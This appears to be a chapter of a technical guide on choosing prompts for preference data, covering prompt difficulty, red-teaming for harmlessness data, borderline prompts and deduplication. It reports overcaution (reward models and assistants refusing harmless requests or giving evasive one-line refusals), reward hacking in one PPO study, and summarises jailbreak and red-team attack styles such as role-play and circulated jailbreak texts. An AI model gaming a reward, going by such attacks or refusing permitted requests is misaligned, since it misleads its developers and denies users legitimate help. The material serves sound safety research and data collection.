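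A developer should probably start with the mix of tasks users request, increase the share of the few tasks where errors do serious harm, and publish the weighting factors it used. Each new round of collection can then focus on tasks where the assistant performs poorly. The developer should measure that performance through human comparisons on new prompts, because a reward model trained on few extraction prompts, for example, is unreliable at scoring extraction.

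## Difficulty targets

Prompts in the same task category can differ widely in difficulty. Finding the date of a contract and finding which of its clauses conflict are both extraction tasks, but a model may always get the first right and almost never the second. A developer who has decided how many extraction prompts to collect still has to decide how hard they should be.

### Why difficulty matters to a rater

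Take a question with a right answer, and suppose the policy answers it correctly with probability p. If the developer samples two answers independently, the chance that exactly one of them is right is

$$2p(1-p)$$

When the policy is right half the time, 50% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, compared with only 9.5% when it is right 5% of the time. At the earlier rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per comparison, each such pair costs $4 to $10 on average in the first case and $21 to $53 in the second.

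The figure is also 9.5% when the policy is right 95% of the time, but the other pairs are then much more useful, because nearly all of them contain two right answers and the rater can choose the clearer one. On the hard question, 90% of pairs contain two wrong answers, and a rater who doesn't notice will probably choose the more convincing mistake. Sampling more answers helps somewhat. Nine answers to the hard question have a 37% chance of including at least one right answer, but the rater has to read all nine to find it.

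### Measuring difficulty

If a program can check the answers, a developer can estimate p by sampling several answers to a prompt and counting the correct ones. For most preference prompts, a program can't check the answers, so researchers use substitutes.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sample N answers to a prompt, score each with a reward model, and take the mean:

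$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j)$$

A low mean indicates a hard prompt. They used ten answers per prompt on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 prompts. As a check, they asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of 800 of these prompts. Its ratings, grouped into four levels, matched theirs in more than 85% of cases.

Ranking prompts by mean reward gives fairly stable results in practice, although in theory the comparison is unreliable because Bradley-Terry training does not put scores for different prompts on the same scale. Two reward models with different training data and loss functions produced rankings with a correlation of about 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings for two policies correlated at about 0.68, and the hardest quarters of those rankings had more than 9,000 prompts in common, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

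Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure the difficulty of a whole comparison rather than of the prompt alone. They split the data in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each comparison's loss under the model that did not train on it. They average the results over three random splits. Computing this validation loss takes less compute than recording when a model learns during training to reliably tell the two answers apart. The two measures correlated at about 0.93 in each of the four models tested.

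Validation loss depends on the label as well as the prompt, so a high loss can mean that the comparison is hard or that its label is wrong.

An AI judge can rate a prompt's difficulty without any answers or labels. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate the prompts in their five preference datasets from very easy to very hard, and it rated most of them medium or hard. They infer that challenging prompts produce stronger alignment, but this doesn't follow from the ratings, because the datasets that gave weaker results also had mostly medium and hard prompts. The ratings also don't depend on the model being trained, so a prompt gets the same rating whether that model is small or large.

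Another approach is to score prompts against a list of criteria. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how researchers built Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts, from 200,000 that visitors had sent to the LMSYS comparison site. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt a quality score based on criteria including specificity, domain knowledge, complexity and technical accuracy. The researchers discarded prompts that scored below 6 and whole topic clusters that averaged below 5. Applied to 150,000 WildChat queries, the same procedure kept about 4,500, or 3%. Such strict filtering suits a benchmark meant to distinguish between strong models, but a training pool chosen this way would be far from the target distribution q because it would leave out nearly everything people asked.

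A prompt can be hard by one of these measures and not by another. Answers to "start with where", OpenAI's example of an unclear InstructGPT prompt, would probably get low rewards, so the prompt would count as hard by mean reward, but it would fail Arena-Hard's test of specificity. A precise question about an obscure tax rule might get equally low rewards but do well on Arena-Hard's criteria. A set of "hard prompts" may therefore contain demanding prompts, confusing ones, or both.

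### Evidence for easier prompts

Xiao and colleagues used DPO to train models on comparisons made without human raters. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected ones. They trained on the hardest quarter of the prompts, then on an equal number drawn at random from the other three quarters, repeating the draw three times.

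The table shows their results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which an automatic judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates are length-controlled to correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
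| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts improved all three models, but easier prompts improved the first two more. Llama improved almost equally with both. The Tülu model also gave answers about 40% longer after training on easier prompts than after training on hard ones. The gap between its two scores was five points after correcting for length and would have been 13 without the correction.

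When Xiao and colleagues trained on each quarter of the prompts separately, results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. Training the Tülu model on the easiest 30% of prompts gave a win rate of 38.9%, versus 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. This gain is probably somewhat inflated, because 30% was the best of several shares they tried on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the score rose only from 38.8 to 40.1.

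The reason hard prompts did worse is less clear. If the policy is right 5% of the time, five samples include a right answer only 23% of the time, so the "preferred" answer is usually wrong too. Xiao and colleagues tried choosing the best of 20 samples for the hardest prompts, which would raise that chance to 64%. They also tried taking the preferred answers from the larger Llama-3-70B. Neither change meaningfully improved the length-controlled win rate, and one version with the larger model's answers lowered it to 26.1%.

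The researchers conclude that the policy's ability is the limit, not the quality of the preferred answers. The experiment with 20 samples only weakly supports this, because a reward model chose which sample was best. If the reward model cannot identify a right answer to a hard question, extra samples also add convincing wrong answers that it might choose.

Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in existing comparisons. They trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on two public datasets, and all four did better when trained on only the easiest 50% to 60% of the comparisons. Easy comparisons in random order worked about as well as the same ones sorted by difficulty. On UltraFeedback, their method raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

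To test whether the hard comparisons were mislabelled, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40%. This did not help, so most of those labels were probably right, though a substantial minority could have been wrong. If a quarter were wrong, flipping every label would leave three-quarters wrong. Flipping labels only where a reward model disagreed with them is a better test. This raised Mistral's win rate to 15.4% and Llama's to 19.1%, much less than removing the hard comparisons did.

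The examples in Gao and colleagues' paper suggest that high validation loss has several causes. In the easiest comparisons, one answer is plain and the other is written in a giggling, childlike voice. Around the 60th percentile, where performance began to fall, the labels are right but the tasks include adding very large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. Some of the hardest comparisons look mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip, and the preferred answer adds a paragraph of travel writing.

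They also tested three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on about 7,000 comparisons to see whether larger models can use harder data. The 3B model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, the 7B model on the easiest 71% and the 14B model on the easiest 81%. These shares are approximate because the researchers located each peak by fitting a parabola to scattered results. Still, the trend suggests that a developer should measure difficulty again for each new policy. A difficulty ranking from a 3B model helped a 7B model somewhat, but less than the 7B model's own ranking did.

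Removing hard comparisons also changes the mix of tasks. All four models scored lower on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, than after ordinary DPO. Mistral's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5 when the model trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, but only to 28.6 with the easiest 60%. The researchers blame both the loss of mathematics examples and Mistral's tendency to give right answers in a conversational format that the test did not accept. Ranking difficulty separately within each task category would avoid the first problem.

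### Stricter and harder selection

*R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also removes prompts based on the model's answers. Its method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), assumes that a bad prompt produces poor and inconsistent answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts, and a reward model's scores identified the best and worst. RIP kept a prompt only if the worst answer's score and length were above the pool's medians and the gap between the best and worst scores was below the median.

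The researchers compared RIP with several filters meant to select harder or more complex prompts. They trained the same model with DPO each time:

| Selection | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| No filter, less extreme rejected answers | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| More topic and intent tags per prompt | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
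| Preferred answers the model finds surprising | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| High "instruction-following difficulty" score | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP had the highest score on every benchmark. All three filters aimed at difficulty did worse than no filter on AlpacaEval 2, though they did slightly better on WildBench.

RIP probably favors easy prompts by Xiao and colleagues' measure, even though it is strict. The mean of 64 scores can't be lower than the lowest score, so selecting prompts whose worst answer scores well tends to raise the mean. If the model gets a mathematics question right 5% of the time, 64 samples have a 96% chance of including both right and wrong answers. The gap between their scores will usually be large if the reward model can tell them apart, so RIP will tend to remove the question.

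Better rejected answers may also explain part of RIP's success. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answer limits what DPO can achieve, and that the quality of the rejected one is often less important. The second row of the table partly conflicts with this. Yu and colleagues kept all the prompts but replaced each worst answer with a less extreme one from the bottom quarter. This didn't improve results on AlpacaEval 2, but it achieved over half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and nearly three-quarters on WildBench.

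RIP reduced the share of low-quality prompts in the pool from 22.9% to 8.9%, according to AI judges' ratings. It also cut the share of prompts that a model had declined to answer on safety grounds from 12.3% to zero. A developer who wants the assistant to learn from such prompts would have to exempt them from the filter.

ByteDance's Pre-PPO method, by contrast, selects prompts with low scores. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding five million new prompts to an existing million had brought no improvement. They used these prompts for reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm, so the prompts belong to the optimization distribution ρ.

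For most of the prompts, a reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave it a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning a tie. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, a problem known as reward hacking.

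They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences in scores between domains. For a model of about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall test score from 34.0, with the original million prompts alone, to 35.1. On a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. Human evaluators also preferred the full method, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4 for the baseline. But the full method also trained on mathematics and coding first, so the evaluators' scores don't isolate the effect of choosing prompts.

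Difficulty may not be the main reason Pre-PPO worked. When Shen and colleagues put back the mathematics and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had removed, results improved slightly. They concluded that the harmful prompts were those for creative writing and role-play, where the reward model detected only large differences between answers. Removing the prompts that this reward model scored inaccurately might have worked about as well as selecting hard ones.

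*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) selected training problems directly by the model's expected success rate. It trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program checked the answers. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower (interval 1.3 to 4.3) with problems the model was expected to solve 25% of the time than with problems it was expected to solve 50% of the time. This fits the formula above, by which two answers differ in correctness 37.5% of the time at a 25% success rate and 50% of the time at a 50% success rate. But the analysis was exploratory, the model was tiny, and the training involved no human preferences.

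### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differing definitions. RIP is meant to select high-quality prompts and the method of Xiao et al. easy ones, but both tend to keep prompts that the model already answers well.

GRPO needs answers to a prompt to vary in quality, because a group of equally good answers gives the model nothing to learn from, whereas RIP treats this variation as a sign of a bad prompt. Both can be right, because the variation has different causes. Answers to a mathematics problem vary because the model sometimes makes mistakes, which a rater can check. Answers to a vague request vary because the model has to guess what the user meant, and the rater has to guess too. A developer could separate the two cases by adding the missing details to a sample of prompts. If the answers then become more consistent, the prompts were vague rather than hard.

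How to treat a prompt with a low reward score also depends on the training method. In the DPO experiments, a low score is a reason to distrust the prompt, because the reward model's mistakes on hard prompts become wrong labels that the policy trains on directly. In PPO, a low score is a reason to keep the prompt, because the policy keeps searching for high-scoring answers, and the greater danger comes from prompts where it can easily score highly without a good answer.

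Model size explains less. Gao and colleagues provide evidence that it matters, but both models in Xiao and colleagues' main contrast have eight billion parameters. The Tülu model had been through only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already completed Meta's post-training, which could explain why Llama handled hard prompts better. RIP also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model with the same thresholds, raising its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%, so choosing well-answered prompts can help larger models too.

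These experiments all measured how prompts affect the policy. A developer who trains a reward model has another reason to keep hard prompts, because without them the reward model must extrapolate to hard questions, where its errors are hardest to notice.

### Whether raters agree on hard prompts

Most of this evidence relies on automatic labels. Xiao and colleagues used reward models both to rank the prompts and to label the answers, and GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's original ratings. The main exception is Yu and colleagues' test on HelpSteer2, which contains about 10,000 prompts with human-rated answers. Keeping half of the prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%. This suggests that RIP's benefit does not depend on reward-model labels, although an automatic judge still scored the result.

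None of these studies reports how often human raters agree on easy and hard prompts. In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, which suggests that raters may agree less on hard prompts. But workers chose their own subjects, so the lower scores could partly reflect differences between the workers.

If agreement falls with difficulty, the usual filters for unreliable labels also remove hard prompts. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time on easy prompts and 60% of the time on hard ones, the filter keeps 73% of the easy pairs and 28% of the hard ones. A pool that was half hard prompts becomes 28% hard. Of the hard pairs that remain, 23% are still mislabeled, compared with about 0.1% of the easy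 ones. A developer with a difficulty target has to check the pool again after filtering the labels.

A prompt that is hard to answer isn't always hard to judge. In four of the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues studied, a separate reward model's scores conflicted with 20% to 30% of the labels, but with a smaller share in the code-only collection. The researchers suggest that missing features and syntax errors make bad code easier to recognize. A rater who can run a program may judge it reliably without being able to write it. For a difficult medical question, the same rater might need a reference answer or a doctor's help.

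Developers can choose hard prompts better by measuring how well raters judge them than by relying on a single difficulty score. They can have several raters judge a few hundred pairs at each level of difficulty, including some with a known right answer, and record both accuracy and agreement. Where raters are accurate, prompts that the policy gets right about half the time are good ones to collect comparisons on. Where raters often agree on the wrong answer, developers should improve the raters' tools or expertise before paying for more comparisons.

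## Adversarial prompts for harmlessness data

A reward model learns little about harm from everyday prompts, because assistants seldom answer them harmfully. If a policy gives harmful answers to such prompts 0.1% of the time, then by the formula in the previous section, at most 0.2% of pairs contain one harmful and one harmless answer. At $2 to $5 per comparison, each of those pairs costs $1,000 to $2,500. With prompts that draw a harmful answer a third of the time, 44% of pairs contain one of each, and the cost per such pair falls to between $4.50 and $11.25.

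DeepMind's Sparrow is an assistant that answers questions with the help of web searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that the starting model seldom produced harmful language unless users provoked it. The researchers could not base their safety rules on its failures, so they took likely harms from the research literature and asked people to try to make the model produce them. Developers call this kind of attack on their own systems red-teaming. It produces harmlessness data, in which people judge which answer does less harm, or whether an answer breaks a rule, instead of which is more useful.

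### Open-ended attacks

Anthropic set few limits for the workers who wrote its adversarial prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) told workers to talk to an assistant and "get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The instructions listed a few sample topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Each worker briefly described their plan before starting.

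At every turn, the worker saw two answers, chose the more harmful one and continued the conversation from there. Showing two answers gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one and also produced comparisons. For training, Anthropic reversed the choice, so the answer the worker did not choose became the preferred answer, y⁺. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

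Workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes, without knowing which one they were talking to:

| Model | Attacks | How hard it was to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Language model shown one sample conversation | 5,152 | Baseline |
| The same, shown 14 samples of good behavior | 21,957 | No clear difference from the baseline |
| Rejection sampling (shows the two least harmful of 16 answers, as scored by a reward model) | 3,981 | Hardest overall |
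| Reinforcement learning | 7,871 | Harder with size, by the reward model's scores |

Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. Their ratings showed no clear trend with model size, unlike the reward model's scores. Those scores are weaker evidence for the models in the last row, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to raise the same scores. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the rejection-sampling models were hard to attack mainly because they gave evasive answers.

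Evasive answers were partly a result of how Anthropic collected the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that each conversation continued from the worse answer, so the comparisons showed models what to avoid but, after the first turn, never showed them a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. A one-line refusal was enough for a very good score. The researchers would have preferred an assistant that explained the harm and tried to talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

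Early versions of the experiment asked workers to pick the less harmful answer, but some found this confusing while trying to provoke harm, and made mistakes. The researchers planned to write clearer instructions and have workers choose the best answer in future. Another solution would be for the attacker to continue from the worse answer and for a second rater to choose the best answer at each turn later, for use in training.

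The harmlessness data also came mostly from Anthropic's first assistant, which accounted for 42,000 of about 44,000 red-team comparisons. None came from the later models trained with reinforcement learning, although the company collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from those models. The harmlessness data therefore mostly compared answers that the later models may no longer have given.

The open brief let workers choose their subjects. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent misconduct such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks that asked for harmful code, though the models had been trained partly on Python. In their own informal tests, they succeeded with role-play attacks, in which the user has the model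 play a malicious character. The workers' data contained no such attacks.

### Naming the rule or the risk

DeepMind gave the people attacking Sparrow a narrower task. Each writer saw one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, and tried to get the assistant to break it through a reasonable conversation. The writer then recorded whether the assistant had broken the rule, which gave a verdict on that rule instead of a preference comparison. DeepMind trained one model to predict these verdicts and others on ordinary comparisons, and used both kinds of model to train Sparrow.

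To test whether naming a specific rule helps writers get a model to break it, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with their starting model. In half, writers targeted a specific rule. In the other half, they targeted a general rule against harm, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule. Writers given a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than writers given the general rule. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people seem less likely to think of as a harm even when it is listed.

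Specific rules also made judgments more consistent. Agreement on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that checked each rule detected violations better than one trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It still scored 0.81 with half the training data. But the researchers built the two classifiers differently and had only 538 conversations to train and test them on, so part of the gap may not come from the rules.

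A list of rules directs writers only to the harms on it. At least 19 of the conversations about the general rule, roughly 3.5%, revealed harms outside DeepMind's list, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. That is enough to justify asking a few writers to look for harms of any kind. Other harms are visible only across many conversations. An assistant that rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists may never break the rule against stereotypes in any one conversation, however skilled the attacker.

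For Llama 2, Meta specified both a subject and a style of attack. The subject categories were crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine and law. The styles included false premises, appeals to authority, misspelling, metaphor, role-play and languages other than English. Combining the two lists gives a grid like those described earlier for ordinary tasks. Such a grid would have led someone to try the role-play attacks that Anthropic's workers missed.

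Meta's annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw unsafe answers, compared several answers to each, and chose the safest according to written guidelines. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger first, then explained the risks, then added information if possible. The preferred answer could therefore show the model how to respond well, which was the main thing Anthropic's data lacked. Meta also asked annotators to label each prompt's risk category.

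At first, Meta's annotators also wrote example answers. Meta stopped collecting these after a few thousand because its model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. From then on, the annotators contributed prompts and judgments.

The grid still depended on risks that Meta already knew about. For later rounds of red-teaming, Meta recruited more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, and assigned them to teams by risk or style. They found that early versions of the model that refused direct requests often answered indirect ones. They used prompts in several languages but targeted only the model's English answers, so Meta learned little about harmful answers in other languages.

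### New answers to old attacks

A developer can also reuse another team's attacks. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with more than 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-team data and one other collection. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where the question was very short or incomplete. Alpaca-7B, an open model that did poorly in their safety tests, generated several answers to each question.

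Annotators checked each question and answer together for 14 kinds of harm, so a harmful question with a safe reply counted as safe. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed reply to a question about making an illegal drug would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings, and used both to fine-tune Alpaca. A sibling project on this approach, Safe RLHF, keeps helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives.

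The full dataset has 361,903 comparisons of each kind but only 16,851 different prompts, or about 21 comparisons per prompt. Because the prompts are reused from Anthropic's data, they also leave out any subject that no worker raised. Keeping only the opening questions loses attacks that build up over several turns, and some of those openings may be harmless by themselves.

Annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Many of the disagreements were probably over pairs where both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

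*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that training on BeaverTails produced an unsafe model, and therefore uses only the dataset's questions, for testing. This is a brief remark, not a controlled comparison, but a plausible explanation is that many pairs contain no safe answer. Annotators labelled 55% of the answers unsafe. Even if the answers to a question were independent, about 31% of pairs would contain two unsafe answers, and the preferred one would still be harmful. A developer who reuses old attacks should sample new answers from the current policy and discard or rewrite pairs with no acceptable answer.

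### Attacks in user traffic

Some users of a public chatbot attack it without being asked, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online. The seven most prominent texts appeared 9,845 times. The share of responses that were harmful ranged from 16% to 71% across the seven texts, counting any response flagged by at least one of two automatic classifiers. The text with the most users (531) had the lowest share.

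These prompts come from people who wanted the result, and they include styles that hired writers may not invent. But a developer who sampled them at random would pay raters to read the same few texts repeatedly. Logs also become outdated. The share of harmful responses in WildChat dropped sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. A developer should therefore rerun logged attacks on its current policy before sending them to raters.

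The logs also cover few kinds of harm. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual, and the other flagged messages made up only about 0.7% of all user messages. Judging by their names, at least three of the seven jailbreaks were also for sexual material, and those three account for about two-thirds of the uses.

The tool probably exaggerates this imbalance. The version that Ji and colleagues describe had seven categories, all concerning hate, self-harm, sex or violence, and none for fraud or invasion of privacy, so a request for help with a scam could easily pass unflagged. WildChat may contain more kinds of attack than the figures show, but finding them would take a classifier with more categories, such as the 14 harms in BeaverTails.

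So logs are better for learning how people attack than for deciding which harms to cover. A developer can take attack styles from its logs and have writers apply them to a list of risks like Meta's.

### Borderline prompts

A reward model trained only on adversarial and everyday prompts can learn to favor refusals too broadly. Raters often prefer a refusal when the prompt is adversarial, and they rarely see a refusal lose on everyday prompts because the policy rarely refuses them. The reward model might then score refusals highly whenever a prompt contains a word such as "bomb" or "kill". Borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, add comparisons in which the refusal loses. If a user asks how to kill a frozen program, and one answer explains how while the other declines, the rater will choose the explanation.

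Meta wrote 210 borderline prompts to test Llama 2, including one that asked for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. Harmless prompts that contain a sensitive word are the easiest of these to write, and raters should have little trouble with them. Harmless requests can also resemble harmful ones in their subject or purpose, as when a novelist asks how forgers get caught or a nurse asks what dose of a drug is dangerous. A rater cannot check that the person asking about the drug is a nurse. The best answer may give only the safety information, and raters will need guidelines to judge it consistently.

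DeepMind's rule against financial advice allows general questions about investment, which suggests a way to write such prompts. A writer can create a matched pair, for example by asking whether to put savings into a particular fund and then asking how such funds work. The reward model has to learn the distinction in the rule if the two prompts have similar length, tone and vocabulary. It may instead learn to favor refusals for rude people if every adversarial prompt is rude and every borderline one is polite.

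Borderline prompts are useful for comparisons only if the policy sometimes refuses them. If it always complies, the rater has no refusal to reject, so the developer has to add one, perhaps from an older and more cautious version of the model. The balance between adversarial and borderline prompts also affects how often the finished assistant refuses harmless requests.

### Skill, pay and strain

Anthropic's red team had 324 workers in the United States, but about 50 of them made 80% of the attacks. Some workers were much better than others at getting harmful answers from the models. Adjusting for skill did not change the main differences between the models, but it can't correct the mix of prompts, which depended heavily on what those 50 people thought of.

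Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Some worked faster by reusing a template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter and aimed at a given group, changing the letter and the group each time. Ganguli and colleagues blamed the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. Each variation counted as an attack, and if one worked, the next probably did too, so the problem would not show up in the number of attacks or the success rate.

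Paying for success would create a different problem, because it is hard to judge whether an attack succeeded. Three reviewers rated each of the 1,000 sampled attacks. Their agreement with one another and with the attacker, corrected for chance, was only 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Judging some attacks also required expertise. A worker who asks for instructions for making a weapon usually can't tell whether they would work, and may mark convincing but made-up instructions as the more harmful of two answers.

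Successful attacks also become more expensive as models improve. Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a violation from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its workers on Upwork, the cost of each successful prompt would rise from $11 to $44, though Meta's specialists presumably charged more.

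Few participants in the Sparrow study reported distress from this work. After writing attacks, they said in 12 of 533 surveys that the task had hurt their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. After reading and rating conversations, they said so in 13 of 209. In an earlier toxicity study that Glaese and colleagues cite, 62.3% of raters reported a larger negative effect than from other language tasks. Glaese and colleagues were surprised by the difference and suggested that mixing harmless rules with harmful ones and letting people skip tasks had helped, but they did not test this. Reading may be harder than writing because a writer chooses what to bring up, while a rater may see disturbing text before deciding to skip it.

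Anthropic surveyed the reviewers who read its attacks and got 49 responses from 15 people. The average rating for "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. The survey was optional, and people who found the work distressing may have stopped early, so the true average could be higher.

Protecting workers can leave a dataset with little material on some serious harms. DeepMind collected less data on its more sensitive rules to protect its workers, and training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attacks on five of those rules, including the ones against stereotypes and insults. The smaller amount of data is one possible cause. Others are that Sparrow found web pages that supported stereotypes, and that many of the people who compared its ordinary answers had never worked with the rules. Anthropic let its workers avoid any topic they wished, which may be one reason its dataset has few attacks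 about child abuse and self-harm.

### Attacks written by models

Having a language model write the attacks would spare human writers and cost much less. Researchers had tried this before Anthropic's project, starting from about 5,000 human attack conversations. Their generated attacks got the target model to make offensive remarks about groups of people and leak personal information. Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare the variety and success of human and automated attacks in future work.

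Anthropic used generated prompts for reinforcement learning. It showed a model about ten good human prompts at a time and had it write more. This produced 369,000 prompts, which Anthropic added to 137,000 from its comparison data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that training was about equally efficient on the two kinds. But raters did not compare answers to the generated prompts, so the result does not show that generated attacks make good prompts for collecting comparisons.

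DeepMind combined the two approaches when it collected ordinary preference data for Sparrow. A model proposed several versions of the user's next message, and a rater chose the best one. The same method could work for attacks, with the model proposing variations and a person selecting those a real attacker might send.

In 2025, Chalkidis found that developers relied increasingly on model-generated data for alignment. Developers disclose so little about their prompts that outsiders can't tell what share of today's adversarial prompts come from models. A model shown ten known attacks will probably produce many variations on them, so a developer should count the different combinations of risk and style that still draw harmful answers, not the total number of attacks. Generated attacks also don't reduce the strain of reading harmful answers.

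## Removing duplicates and benchmark questions

A pool of 10,000 prompts may contain far fewer than 10,000 different requests, because people resend questions, copy popular prompts from websites, and run scripts that fill in the same template thousands of times. Each comparison costs a developer $2 to $5, and the fortieth copy of a prompt costs as much as the first but adds much less. The pool may also contain benchmark questions, and training on them makes the benchmark scores misleading. Developers use similar tools to find duplicates and benchmark questions.

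### Finding copies, from cheap to expensive

A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. The methods that use the least compute calculate a short key for each prompt and compare only prompts whose keys match.

Exact matching compares hashes, which are numbers computed from the whole text, usually after a program has converted it to lower case and removed extra spaces. This finds texts that people copy unchanged, such as the seven jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 times in WildChat, but it misses a copy with one added word. Some languages need more preparation. Arabic writers use several forms of the letter alef and often omit vowel marks, so *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric language model, describes merging such variants before checking training data against benchmarks.

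Prefix matching treats prompts as duplicates if they begin with the same text. It works well for templates that start with a fixed instruction, such as a request for a Facebook ad with a different product each time. It misses templates in which the changing part comes first, such as a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", one of OpenAI's made-up examples for InstructGPT. Prefix matching can also group unrelated requests. Another of OpenAI's examples starts with at least 100 characters introducing "a highly intelligent question answering bot", so matching on the first 100 characters would treat any two questions with that introduction as duplicates.

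A containment test checks whether one whole prompt occurs inside another, which requires a searchable index of the text. If a customer submits a draft, adds a line and submits it again, the test matches the two versions because the second contains the first, even if the new line is at the top. It doesn't match two Facebook ads for different products, since neither prompt contains the other. Very short prompts also occur inside long ones by accident. For example, "Who is Batman?" is in a list of questions in one of OpenAI's examples, but someone who asks only that has sent a different request.

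MinHash estimates how much of their text two prompts share, wherever in the prompts it occurs. A program breaks each prompt into overlapping word sequences, such as every run of five words. For prompts with sets of sequences A and B, the similarity is the number of sequences in both divided by the number in either:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The program uses a hash function to assign every sequence an effectively random number, and records only the lowest number for each prompt. Every sequence in the two prompts is equally likely to have the lowest number of all. The recorded numbers match if that sequence occurs in both prompts, which has probability s. Using 100 different hash functions gives each prompt a signature of 100 numbers.

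To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the program cuts each one into b bands of r numbers, and compares two prompts only if they agree on all the numbers in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability sʳ, so they disagree on every band with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

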